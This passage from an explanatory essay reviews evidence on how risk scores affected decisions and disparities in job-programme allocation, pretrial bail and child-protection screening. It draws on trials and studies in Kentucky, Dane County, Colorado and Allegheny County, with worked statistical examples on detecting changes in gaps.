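| Austrian-style, existing places | – | – | 3.4 |
| Belgian-style with equal true positive rates, existing places | 40.9% | 36.8% | 4.1 |
| Belgian-style, five times the places | 35.1% | 34.2% | 0.9 |
| Austrian-style, five times the places | 35.3% | 34.1% | 1.2 |
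| Belgian-style with equal true positive rates, five times the places | 36.2% | 33.2% | 3.0 |

Requiring equal true positive rates, one half of equalized odds, left a larger gap. It lowered women's risk scores to bring them closer to men's, and fewer women then got places in the effective programmes.

The two policies produced the same overall unemployment rate, which weakens the argument that Austria's approach is more efficient. But they also hardly differ in their effect on the gap. The forecasts do not account for uncertainty in the estimated effects, so a difference of 0.2 or 0.3 points is weak evidence for preferring one policy. The results with five times as many places also assume that programmes would work equally well at that scale, which is less plausible.

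The forecasts also assume that caseworkers follow the list and choose the best programme for each person. Choosing programmes at random instead raised the overall rate by about 1.5 points with existing places. In the earlier Swiss pilot, caseworkers largely ignored a tool's suggestions, which no one could have predicted from old records. Zezulka and Genin suggest that agencies check a new policy's effects by partly randomizing it once it is in use.

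### Why gaps need large samples

Even a perfect trial can miss a large change in a gap. Suppose a trial includes N people, randomly gives half of each group the tool, and measures an outcome with variance σ². The variance of the estimated average effect is

σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2) = 4σ²/N.

If one group makes up a share s of the people, the effect on that group has a variance of 4σ²/(sN), and the effect on the other has a variance of 4σ²/((1 − s)N). The change in the gap is the difference between the two effects, so their variances add:

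variance of the change in the gap = (4σ²/N) × 1/(s(1 − s)).

With equal groups, 1/(s(1 − s)) is 4. With a 20% minority it is 6.25. The table shows what this means for an outcome that affects 25% of people:

| | Average effect | Change in gap, equal groups | Change in gap, 20% minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance compared with the average effect | 1 | 4 | 6.25 |
| 95% margin of error with 2,000 people (points) | ±3.8 | ±7.6 | ±9.5 |
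| People needed for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point change | 2,400 | 9,400 | 14,700 |

A trial of 2,000 people with a 20% minority could fail to detect that the tool had widened the gap by nine points. Detecting a change half as large requires four times as many people.

The Dane County data are about this size, with 1,891 cases, and women make up 21% of them. Non-white women make up 8%, so the variance factor for them is almost 14. In the much larger admissions experiment, seeing the higher score helped applicants from underrepresented minorities by 1.3 points more than others, with a 95% interval of roughly −1.2 to 3.8. The top of that interval is almost as high as the average admission rate among applicants with different scores. The experiment therefore gives much stronger evidence that the scores had little effect overall than that they had no effect on the gap.

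A trial that reports "no significant change in disparity" should also give the interval around its estimate. Testing for a significant effect in each group separately does not show whether the effects differ between groups. They may differ even if neither is significant, and they may be equal even if only one is.

### When one case affects another

Trials can also give misleading results when people compete for places. Suppose an office has 100 training places for 2,000 jobseekers, and training prevents long-term unemployment for half of those who take it. In a trial, caseworkers see scores for 1,000 of the jobseekers and respond by giving them 70 of the places, leaving 30 for the other 1,000. Training prevents 35 cases among people with scores and 15 among people without. The tool seems to lower long-term unemployment by 2 percentage points, but the office has prevented 50 cases in total,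 the same number as before.

The result for the gap can have the wrong sign. Suppose the jobseekers belong to two equal groups, each of which used to get 50 places, split evenly between people who would and would not have scores in the trial. The 20 extra places for people with scores go equally to both groups, but all 20 places taken from people without scores come from the second group:

| Places | With scores | Without scores | Total |
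|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 35 | 25 | 60 |
| Second group | 35 | 5 | 40 |

The second group has lost ten places, yet the tool would appear in the trial to have helped this group three times as much as the first. This is because the trial compares people with scores to a control group, and the people with scores took their places from that control group.

Chiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion*, studied school recommendations in New York City, where students submit a ranked list chosen from more than 900 high school programmes. Recommending a good nearby programme can help a student who would otherwise have missed it. But in simulations, recommending every suitable programme to every eligible student created so much competition that acceptance rates fell sharply, even for students whose predicted chance of an offer had been at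 least 99%. The students with the fewest good options nearby suffered most.

The researchers therefore limited how many students received a recommendation for each programme. In their trial, 5.6% of the 444 students with recommendations got into a recommended programme, while 3.3% of the 822 control students got into one that would have been recommended to them. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.071), but no student with a recommendation was rejected from a recommended programme. Chiang and colleagues also cite a 2026 study of online job search advice in which the gains in employment and earnings shrank as more people received the advice.

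The admissions experiment also had a limited number of places, but Lee and colleagues expect that this mattered little because so many people applied. To measure such effects, researchers can randomize whole offices or towns and vary the share of people in each who receive the tool.

A trial may underestimate a tool's effects if the same staff decide cases with and without it. A judge who sees scores in half of all cases may learn which facts the tool weighs most heavily and apply the same reasoning to the other half, which makes the control cases resemble the cases with scores. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed only first arrests to make it more plausible that one case did not influence another, but this would not stop a judge from learning general lessons from the scores.

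Randomizing judges or caseworkers instead of cases keeps the control group separate, but it reduces precision because cases with the same caseworker tend to turn out alike. If each caseworker handles m cases and the outcomes of any two have correlation ρ, the variance of the average effect grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 50 cases per caseworker and a correlation of only 0.05, the variance is almost three and a half times as large. The loss of precision may be smaller for a gap between groups, because a caseworker who is strict with both groups shifts both rates, and much of that shift cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other.

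### Do the effects last?

A short trial may miss effects that take time to appear or make a temporary effect look lasting. If people count as long-term unemployed only after 12 months without work, six-month results cannot show who will reach that point. In a national trial of Job Corps, a US training programme for disadvantaged young people, earnings rose for several years after the programme, but the gains did not last.

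Stevenson argues that this is typical of reforms limited enough for researchers to test in randomized trials. She draws on a survey of 122 criminal justice trials over about fifty years, covering programmes such as counselling, job training, intensive probation and boot camps. Only 29 of the trials (24%) found a statistically significant benefit. In 77 (63%), the estimated effect was at least in the right direction. Programmes that succeeded in one place usually failed when tried elsewhere.

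She also restates this finding in more abstract terms, though not as an explanation of it. The social world is full of "stabilizers", forces such as segregated access to opportunity that push people back toward the lives they would otherwise have led. "Cascades", in which a small change sets off a series of larger ones, are rare. A job might help a former prisoner find housing, for example, and stable housing might help them stop using drugs, but few programmes in the trials started such a chain.

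Many of the trials were small, so some probably missed real benefits. Stevenson replies that if the programmes worked, about 40% of the trials should have found a worthwhile benefit, even if each had only a 40% chance of detecting one. This is good evidence that most of the programmes had small effects or none, but it does not show that any particular programme failed. A small benefit may be worth having if it costs little and reaches many people.

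The magazine Vital City published several responses to Stevenson's paper. *The Hubris of Social Scientists* agrees with her main claim and that the problem extends beyond criminal justice. *Is Transformational Change the Only Thing That Matters?* accepts that most reforms have little lasting effect but defends gradual progress, in which many failures precede a success. *The Precautionary Principle* calls the attack on evidence-based policy misguided and prefers focused changes to the uncertainties of systemic reform. Stevenson acknowledges those uncertainties, since nobody can test a systemic reform on a small scale first. In a 2024 interview with Social Science Bites, she said that her paper "is not saying 'nothing works ever.'"

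Her argument applies more to some effects of decision tools than to others. She notes that researchers seldom test direct effects, such as whether a subsidized job raises employment while the subsidy lasts. If a risk score leads judges to detain fewer black defendants, it directly changes the detention gap, and it can do so again with each new set of defendants as long as judges keep responding to it. By contrast, a dropout warning in eighth grade can raise graduation rates only if the help that follows has effects that last four years.

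## What happened when courts used risk scores?

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a model on arrests in New York City and simulated what would have happened if the model, rather than judges, had decided whom to release. The results suggested that misconduct, measured mainly by missed court dates, could have fallen by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail. Alternatively, the city could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no rise in misconduct. Racial disparities could have fallen at the same time.

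Courts usually give the score to a judge, who can ignore it. Studies in Kentucky, Virginia, Travis County (Texas) and Dane County (Wisconsin) found that judges responded to the scores in all four places, but none found a clear fall in crime.

### Kentucky's release recommendations

Kentucky has scored defendants before trial since 1976. In March 2011, the state introduced a version with 12 questions, which *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces. Another pending case added seven points, a past conviction for escape added three, and having no settled local address added two. Scores of 0–5 counted as low risk, 6–13 as moderate and 14–24 as high. Judges heard the risk level but not the exact score.

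In the months before June 2011, 90% of defendants were at low or moderate risk, but judges released only 32% of these people without money bail. In 2018, a judge in the state's Fayette County set bail of $7,500 for a man who could not pay it and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

HB 463, the law that took effect in June 2011, recommended no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for those at high risk. The scoring stayed the same, and most judges already knew the risk levels, so Albright (2024) could separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*.

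Albright models a judge who weighs the risk of misconduct against the cost of detention. In a simple version, the judge releases a defendant without bail if

p × c < d,

where p is the probability of misconduct, c is what misconduct costs the judge and d is the cost of detention as the judge sees it. The cost c includes blame, which falls mostly on lenient judges. As McKay points out, people notice when a released defendant commits a crime, but nobody can see that a jailed defendant would have behaved well. Suppose c is four times d, so the judge releases people whose risk is below 25%. If a recommendation lets the judge share the blame with the legislature, and c falls to 2.5 times d, the judge will release people whose risk is below 40%. The prediction, p, has not changed.

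After HB 463, release without money bail rose by 10–15 percentage points, or about half, among low- and moderate-risk defendants compared with high-risk defendants. This suggests that recommendations did more than inform judges, because HB 463 should otherwise have changed little.

Albright also compared defendants just below and just above the cut-off between moderate and high risk. After the law, those just below were 13.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail. But they had already been 6.1 points more likely to avoid it before the law, because judges heard "moderate" instead of "high" and because fewer of these defendants had felony records. The remaining 7.6 points can be attributed to the recommendation. For comparison, 16% of defendants just above the cut-off avoided money bail.

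Some judges may have ignored the risk levels until the law made them mandatory, in which case the 6.1-point estimate would be too low. Albright checked this at the cut-off between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation was the same on both sides. The jump was 6.7 points before the law and 8.3 points after it, which suggests that judges used the levels in about 81% of cases before the law (6.7 / 8.3). Correcting for this raises the 6.1-point estimate to 7.5 points and lowers the estimated effect of the recommendation to 6.2 points.

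The recommendation also mattered when a score could give a judge almost no new information. Among people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors, release without money bail rose by 14–15 percentage points from 66%. This is good evidence that the law did more than inform judges, but weaker evidence that blame was the reason, because judges also had to explain any departure from the recommendation, and some may have followed it to avoid doing so.

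Stevenson studied the same law in 2018, using more than a million Kentucky cases, and found a large change in bail but only a small increase in releases. Missed court dates and new arrests before trial also rose, as expected when more people are released. Judges gradually returned to their old habits.

### Less leniency at the same score

Before HB 463, black and white defendants at low or moderate risk were about equally likely to avoid money bail. Afterwards, white defendants were 10 percentage points more likely to avoid it. Albright estimates that the recommendation raised the rate of avoiding money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for black defendants.

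Black defendants had an average risk score of 6.4, compared with 5.3 for white defendants, mainly because more of them had missed court before or had felony or violent convictions. If judges had always followed the recommendation and required money bail from everyone rated high risk, black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail. The actual gap was 9.3 percentage points, so most of it came from judges' own choices.

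These choices need not mean that any judge treated black and white defendants differently. Albright finds that the gap arose mainly between judges, because those who saw more black defendants responded less to the recommendation. Suppose a rural court and a city court each release 30% of their low-risk defendants without bail, whatever their race. The rural court follows a new recommendation more closely than the city court:

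| | White defendants | Black defendants | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rural court | 800 | 50 | 30% | 50% |
| City court | 200 | 150 | 30% | 35% |

Across both courts, the rate rises by 17 points for white defendants and by just under 9 points for black defendants, even though each court treats everyone alike. Persuading the city court to follow the recommendation would close this gap, but telling individual judges to ignore race would not.

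Albright suggests that judges in more racially mixed places may feel that a recommendation gives them less political cover. The data can't show whether this is the reason, because city courts might also have fuller jails, different prosecutors or defendants with more serious charges.

Stevenson found that the law had no effect on the racial gap in detention after she allowed trends to differ by region. This doesn't contradict Albright's result, because bail and detention are different outcomes, as many people pay bail and leave. Allowing for regional trends may also remove the differences between courts that widened the gap in bail.

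### Effects that faded

On January 14, 2013, Travis County, which includes Austin, went from using no research-based risk score, apart from a small pilot, to scoring more than 75% of the people it booked into jail. Its tool, part of the Ohio Risk Assessment System, uses a defendant's age, missed court dates, past time in jail, job, housing and drug use. A pretrial officer calculates the score, often recommends release or detention, and passes any release recommendation on to a judge.

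Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, compared people booked just before and just after the change. The county had not announced the exact date, so nobody could have timed an arrest to fall on one side of it. Release on a bond that required no money rose by 6.5%, and detention fell by 8.5%. Neither effect lasted more than two months. Violent crime before trial did not increase, but there were some signs that nonviolent crime did.

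The 2018 working paper by Sloan and colleagues gives slightly different estimates, with no-money bonds rising by 3–5 percentage points and detention falling by about 3 points. To test whether chance could explain these changes, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the policy had started on each of 910 earlier dates. Only about 2% of these false dates produced as large a rise in no-money bonds, and about 4% produced as large a fall in detention, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

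The working paper breaks the results down by poverty rather than race. The effects on bonds and detention were two to three times as large for poor defendants as for others, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out equal effects. A larger effect for poor defendants would make sense, because people with money could already pay for their release.

The reason the effects faded is less clear. Judges and pretrial staff were trained when the tool was introduced, and they may have paid less attention to the scores as the novelty wore off. The evidence that the effects faded is also weaker than the evidence for the initial effect. The researchers could measure the initial effect by comparing people arrested days apart, but to track it over time they had to compare people arrested months apart, and other things in the county might have changed in between.

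Judges in Virginia also see risk scores when sentencing people for certain felonies. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that people with high scores got longer sentences and people with low scores got shorter ones. It found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. Albright cites the study as another case in which judges were more lenient toward white defendants than toward black defendants with the same score.

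*Judging Risk* found that Virginia judges varied greatly in how they used risk scores, even though the state had a reputation as a national model for using risk assessment. It also found that the judges were divided in a survey about whether scores belonged in sentencing at all. In a brief on Kentucky and Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) conclude that the effects of risk assessment tools "depend crucially on how judges use them."

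### The Dane County trial

The strongest evidence comes from the randomized trial in Dane County, which ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The county, which includes Madison, had been debating racial disparities in its justice system for several years. Campaigners said that black people made up 48% of its jail population but 5–6% of its residents.

The county adopted the Public Safety Assessment, which uses a person's age, criminal history and current charge. It scores the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest, each from 1 to 6, and gives a warning flag for violent crime. A second step combines these with local policy to recommend bail and a level of supervision. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) describes how the trial worked. The commissioner, the court official who set bail, received a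 printout with the scores and the recommendation in a random half of first hearings.

A commissioner could grant a "signature bond", which requires no money, or set cash bail. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, report the final results. Commissioners moved modestly toward the recommendations, setting cash bail more often for people with high scores and less often for people with low ones. For people with a score of 5 for new arrests, the decisions were:

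| | Without printout | With printout |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 58% | 45% |
| Cash bail of $500 or less | 19% | 30% |
| Higher cash bail | 23% | 25% |

The change in high bail was not statistically significant, but the other two changes were. In the first year's data, the printout also made the type and amount of bail more uniform.

None of this measurably changed later outcomes. Before their cases ended, 28% of people in the printout group and 27% of the others were arrested again. The groups also did not differ significantly in violent arrests, missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

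Griffin and colleagues write that the tool "simply had no effect", which is slightly too strong. The interim figures imply about 5,000 cases in total, which gives a margin of error of roughly 2.5 percentage points either way for new arrests and about twice that for a change in the gap between white and non-white defendants. The trial therefore rules out large effects on new arrests, but it could have missed a moderate change in that gap.

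They offer two "best guesses" about why outcomes did not improve. One is that the tool sorted people poorly. Among people who spent at least a day out of jail before their cases ended, those with high scores missed court only slightly more often than those with low scores. This comparison may understate the tool's accuracy if commissioners set high bail for the riskiest people at each score, because those people would have had less time out of jail in which to miss court.

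The other is that bail does little to change behaviour. Griffin and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of the people arrested would misbehave with a signature bond but not with, say, low cash bail (the "preventable" group in principal fairness terms), and that the rest would behave the same either way.

If that is right, the tool never had much chance. At score 5, the printout led to cash bail for an extra 13% of people. If 5% of them responded to it, misconduct in this group would fall by

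0.13 × 0.05 = 0.0065,

or about two-thirds of a percentage point. Detecting a change that small would take a trial of well over 100,000 people with this score. The extra leniency toward people with low scores would also push the overall rate slightly the other way.

A better risk score would help only a little, because it would still rank people by risk rather than by benefit. Even a tool that found exactly the people who respond to bail could prevent misconduct in at most 5% of cases. The county might gain more from a different action, such as the text message reminders it was already expanding during the trial. Both groups could benefit from the reminders, so they don't bias the comparison, but they may have left fewer missed court dates for the tool to prevent.

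Neither explanation is certain, and the 5% depends on a statistical estimate of a group that nobody can observe directly. The Access to Justice Lab at Harvard, which ran the trial, is conducting randomized studies of the same tool elsewhere. Griffin and colleagues planned to check whether the two explanations hold there too and to report the combined results to Dane County.

### Would the tool have done better alone?

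If judges ignore good advice, a court might do better by letting the tool decide. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested this on the trial's interim data. They counted both unnecessary bail and releases followed by a new arrest as mistakes.

The judge departed from the tool's recommendation in just over 30% of cases, and in those cases the recommendation was usually harsher than the judge's decision. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points (95% interval about 1.7 to 9.5), but did not significantly change the judge's rate of mistakes for white, non-white, male or female defendants. There was no clear sign that the judge knew when to override the tool.

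The tool alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly because it would have set bail for more people who would not have been arrested again. This difference was clear among non-white defendants and among men. For non-white defendants, the tool's overall error rate was also significantly higher than the judge's, so letting it decide could have harmed the people the county most wanted to protect. Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested the language model Llama 3, which was harsher than the judge too.

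Whether the judge or the tool does better could depend on how much one cares about avoiding unnecessary bail relative to preventing crime, so Ben-Michael and colleagues varied the weight on unnecessary bail from a hundredth to a hundred times the weight on a new arrest. The judge performed better than the tool whenever unnecessary bail counted at least 1.78 times as much as a new arrest. At lower weights, neither was clearly better.

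They also looked for cases where showing the recommendation would help. The best rule they found was to show it only for people with the violence flag and fairly high scores for both missed court dates and new arrests. That rule would have lowered the rate of mistakes by only about one percentage point.

This measure counts bail as correct even when it would not prevent an arrest. If only about 5% of people respond to bail, a tool could score higher than the judge on this measure without reducing crime.

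### Why the simulated gains did not appear

In the New York simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues asked what would happen if an accurate model made every decision and everyone it selected for detention stayed in jail. In the field studies, by contrast, courts mostly used simpler scores, left the decision to judges and often set bail that people could pay. An invented example shows how much the last two differences can matter.

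Suppose 250 of 1,000 defendants would miss court if released, and judges pick 200 people to hold. Without a tool, the judges pick 60 of those 250 defendants. If the tool selected the 200 people instead, it would pick 100 of the 250.

| | Missed court without tool | Missed court with tool | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool decides, and everyone it picks stays in jail | 190 | 150 | 21% |
| Judges decide, but follow the tool in a fifth of disagreements | 190 | 182 | 4% |
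| The same, but half of those picked pay bail and leave | 220 | 216 | 2% |

The first row resembles the simulation. The last is closer to Dane County, where the recommendation led the judge to agree with the tool in less than a fifth of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed. The tool's predictions are the same in every row. The last row assumes that people who pay bail behave as they would have if released without it.

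Overrides don't necessarily reduce the gains, because a judge may have information that the tool lacks, such as that a defendant's brother has promised to drive him to court. To test whether overrides help, researchers can compare the judge and the tool at the same release rate. Suppose the tool recommends releasing 700 of 1,000 defendants, and the judge also releases 700 but replaces 50 of those recommended with 50 others. If 15 of the judge's 50 miss court and only 10 of the tool's 50 would have, the overrides cause five extra missed court dates. Because the judge jailed the tool's 50, researchers can't observe how many would have missed court and have to estimate the number with a method such as the comparison of lenient and strict judges.

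Judges may also override risk scores because they have aims other than preventing reoffending. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so youth raises a risk score. But judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy because they see young people as less to blame. Stevenson and Doleac found that Virginia's judges kept giving young defendants lighter sentences despite their high scores, which partly explains why the scores did not reduce reoffending.

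They argue that this conflict may have led earlier studies to overstate how often judges predict badly. A simulation that counts only misconduct treats leniency toward a high-risk 19-year-old as a mistake, even if the judge understood the risk and accepted it. Courts may therefore be able to achieve some of the simulated gains only by locking up more young people.

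## What happened when child-protection workers were given risk scores?

Child-protection agencies in the United States receive about four million calls a year alleging child abuse or neglect, and they cannot visit every family. Staff have minutes to decide which reports to screen in for investigation. An investigation may bring a family help, and in extreme cases it ends with the child in foster care. Grimon and Mills (2026) point out in *Better Together?* that investigations can also be intrusive and traumatic. About 37% of American children go through one before adulthood.

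Most of the tools described below rate a child from 1 to 20 by how likely the agency is to remove the child from home within two years. Removal is a decision by the authorities, so if caseworkers have removed Black children too readily, a model trained on removals may rate similar children as high-risk even if it never uses race. Grimon and Mills therefore checked one tool against hospital records that its developers did not have. Children with higher scores later had more hospital visits of the kinds that doctors associate with maltreatment, and this held across the main racial, gender and income groups. The score carries information about harm, though it could still be too high for some groups.

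This tool, used in Colorado, relies mostly on a family's past dealings with the agency and leaves out the allegation in the current call. A child nobody has reported before can therefore get a low score even when the caller describes sexual abuse, which state law requires the agency to investigate.

### A trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills ran a randomized trial in one of Colorado's largest counties from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to review new reports. They could look up the risk score for a randomly chosen group of households, while the screen showed no score for the rest. Households stayed in the same group if someone reported them again. Teams did not have to look at the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it. The investigators who visited families did not have the tool.

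The trial covered 4,681 children. To measure harm without relying on the agency's own judgements, Grimon and Mills counted six kinds of hospital visit, starting 30 days after a child entered the trial:

| Visits per child | Without score | Effect of access to score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, urgent or trauma admissions | 0.543 | −13% | 0.11 |
| Admissions with an injury | 0.166 | −21% | 0.07 |
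| Avoidable emergency visits | 0.137 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Visits involving drugs or alcohol | 0.079 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.14 |
| Maltreatment confirmed by a doctor | 0.012 | −16% | 0.59 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the tool had no effect. None of the six results has a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05, but all six are in the same direction. An index that averages them fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). In the August 2025 version, Grimon and Mills (2025) had estimated the fall in injury admissions at 29% instead of 21%.

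The researchers had chosen the six outcomes before the trial, but not the index, and its p-value is only just below the threshold. They had not planned to test the most striking result either. Without the score, 1.5% of children were in the worst hundredth of the index, compared with 0.6% with the score, a difference of about 20 children. The trial found no clear change in repeat reports or removals, but it was too small to detect even a fairly large change in removals.

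A temporary fault hid the scores of 11% of the children whose scores should have been available. These children fared about the same as those in the control group, which supports the result.

The evidence on gaps in harm between groups is weaker. Without the tool, Hispanic children, girls and children in families receiving food stamps suffered significantly more harm than other children. Workers' access to the score appeared to reduce the racial, ethnic, gender and income gaps by 50–80%, but none of these reductions is statistically significant. Earlier drafts reported a highly significant result for the four gaps together, but it was caused by a software error.

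Among children with below-median scores in the control group, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to screen in Black children for investigation than other children. When the score was available, the two rates were similar. This is a very large change, but the trial included only 170 Black children. The smallest group in the comparison had 23 children, so its rate has a margin of error of up to 20 points either way, or more if siblings count as one decision. The result suggests that a low score can correct an exaggerated impression of risk, but it needs to be replicated somewhere with more Black families.

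### Better choices at the same score

Access to the tool seems to have changed which children teams investigated among those with similar scores. It did not lead teams to investigate more children overall, or more children with high scores.

The evidence comes from the 70% of children whom teams screened out. With the tool, these children later had a harm index 0.06 lower than the screened-out children in the control group (a result just short of significance). Nobody investigated either set of children, so the teams with the tool must have left out safer ones. Because the trial's two groups started out alike on average, the children whom those teams did investigate must have been at greater risk, by

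0.06 × 0.70 / 0.30 = 0.14 standard deviations.

Yet these riskier children suffered slightly less harm than the investigated children in the control group. Otherwise the index could not have fallen by 0.05 overall. The benefit therefore depends on investigations preventing harm. The trial could not test this separately because it randomized scores, not investigations.

Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when teams had the tool, compared with 6% when teams did not. This is a second sign that teams made better choices with the tool.

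Grimon and Mills think the score helped by summarizing a long and disorganized family history, which left the team more time to think about the current call. The teams' notes give this some support. With the tool, notes were 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and 4 points more likely to use words such as "new", "prior" or "immediate", which relate the call to the family's past. The reduction in harm came almost entirely from complicated cases, where the notes contained a question mark or a word such as "unclear". It was about 0.10 standard deviations in these cases and zero in the others.

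They also suggest that workers considered who would benefit from a visit, as well as who was at risk. Of the children with the highest score, 30% had already been through an investigation in the past year, and another investigation might have added little. If so, workers were informally applying the benefit rule. But no one asked the teams to estimate benefits, so this explanation is a guess, though it fits the data. The trial also can't show whether the score itself mattered. A screen that reminded teams to consider the family's history might have worked just as well.

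### Would following the score have worked better?

The law did not allow the tool to decide alone, so Grimon and Mills simulated a rule that investigates the 30% of children with the highest scores. They used the control group's records and filled in the missing outcomes with assumptions that favoured the tool:

- If the team and the tool would have made the same decision, the child's recorded outcome stands.
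- If the team investigated but the tool would not have, they assumed that the child would have done just as well without a visit.
- If only the tool would have investigated, they subtracted an assumed benefit from the child's recorded harm, and tried a range of values for it.

Even so, teams with the tool did slightly better than the tool alone unless an investigation reduced harm by more than one standard deviation. That reduction would be about twice the difference in harm between children who went into foster care and children who did not. The teams' advantage was not statistically significant, so the abstract's claim that the combination "would outperform" automation is stronger than the estimates of harm can support.

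In the simulation, the tool deciding alone would have sent investigators to significantly more Hispanic and low-income families than teams did without it. There was no sign that this would have reduced harm to those children any further.

A county could also keep its teams but require them to investigate every child with a score of 20. In the control group, children with that score whom teams chose not to investigate later had an average harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above the mean. When teams had the tool, the average for such children was 0.1 standard deviations above the mean. Teams that could see the score were already investigating most of the children whom such a rule would protect.

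### A trial with supervisors

Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, tested a score at a different point in the process, when supervisors in Northampton County decide which cases need closer scrutiny. In a trial covering 4,752 referrals over 14 months, access to the score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment.

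Unlike the Colorado teams, these supervisors directed more help to children with high scores. The fall in later reports is encouraging but hard to interpret. Neighbours no longer see a child at home after a foster placement, so placement could reduce reports even if it didn't help the child. Services increase reports, because they bring more professionals into contact with the family, and professionals make most reports.

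Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial gaps in decisions or outcomes, but a trial of this size could miss a moderate change. For an outcome that affects a quarter of children, the margin of error for a change in the gap would be about 5 percentage points either way, even with two groups of equal size.

### Allegheny County before and after

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced the best-known tool of this kind, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, in August 2016. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, studied 79,725 neglect reports from 2010 to 2019, half of which involved a Black child. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the tool under contract to the county, still work with it on other projects, and have interests in a data analytics company.

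If a score is above 17 and the family has a child aged 16 or under, staff see a "high risk" notice and the county's default is to investigate. Staff need a supervisor's approval to screen out the report.

Before the tool arrived, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to screen in a report about a Black child than one about a white child. Afterwards, the screen-in rate fell by 4.0 points for Black children and 0.7 for white children, so the gap shrank by 3.3 points, or 31%. Among reports with the same score and similar details, the gap shrank from 6.4 points to 3.3. The largest change was for scores of 18 to 20, where the gap had been 9.2 points and fell by 6.0. The default applies to most of these reports. It raised the screen-in rate for both groups, but more for white children, because staff had been screening out more of the high-scoring white children.

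The racial gap in removals within three months also narrowed. To check whether this was part of a wider trend, Rittenhouse and colleagues used abuse reports as a comparison. Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate all of these, so the tool could not affect which ones staff screened in. The gap fell by 1.7 points more for neglect reports than for abuse reports, a difference equal to 48% of the original gap. The 95% interval runs from a fall of 3.5 points to a rise of 0.1.

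Narrower gaps could come from worse decisions, so the researchers also counted likely mistakes, as shares of all neglect reports:

| | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screened out, but child removed within six months | 1.5% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| Investigated, but no allegation confirmed | 21.7% | 17.8% | 24.8% | 20.2% |

Both kinds of mistake became less common in both groups. Among abuse reports, the share of investigations that confirmed nothing rose over the same period, so a general trend is unlikely to explain the improvement. But the gap in missed cases was 1.5 points both before and after the tool was introduced. These counts are also accurate only if the agency's later decisions were correct, and a caseworker may wrongly remove a child or fail to confirm a true allegation.

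Because nothing was randomized, the results depend on the assumption that the gaps would have stayed the same without the tool. Rittenhouse and colleagues know of no other change in screening at that time. In their yearly figures, the overall gap in screening dropped sharply when the tool arrived and then grew again, while the reduction among high-scoring reports lasted. This suggests that the default had a more lasting effect than the score.

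### Criticism of the Allegheny tool

The county adopted the tool partly to reduce racial bias, but GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) reports that the tool's recommendations were more racially unequal than the workers' decisions. Rittenhouse and colleagues reply that the comparison is theoretical, since the county never meant the tool to work without people. Both findings can be true, because a tool's recommendations may be more unequal than staff decisions while its use still narrows the gaps in those decisions, as the Colorado simulation also suggested for low-income and Hispanic families.

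Another objection concerns how the gap between Black and white children narrowed. According to the county's summary of an earlier evaluation, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019), the gap in cases opened for services shrank because more white children had cases opened. NCCPR (2019), an advocacy group for families, replied that the county was celebrating having labelled more white parents as child abusers. This is a version of the levelling-down objection, and whether it succeeds depends on whether those families needed help. The later data weaken it for screening and removals, where the gap narrowed mainly because the rates for Black children fell. In the 2015–2019 data, removals within three months fell by 1.4 points for neglect reports about Black children and rose by 0.5 points for those about white children.

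Civil-liberties critics object that the scores are secret. The Associated Press found that families and their lawyers are not allowed to know them, so parents can never be sure whether the tool influenced their case. Nor can they find out whether a mistake in their file raised their score. This complaint is about procedure, so a smaller racial gap does not resolve it.

Disability-rights advocates worry about the data the tool uses, which include public medical records, according to GroupLens. A parent who gets treatment through a public programme may appear in those records when a parent with private insurance does not, and could get a higher score for having sought help. The designers of the Colorado tool left disability out of the model. In Allegheny County, Rittenhouse and colleagues measured gaps only by race, so their results cannot show whether the tool disadvantages parents with disabilities.

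Rittenhouse and colleagues note that Oregon halted a similar tool over its possible effect on Black families, and that California abandoned plans for one partly because of concerns about racial equity.

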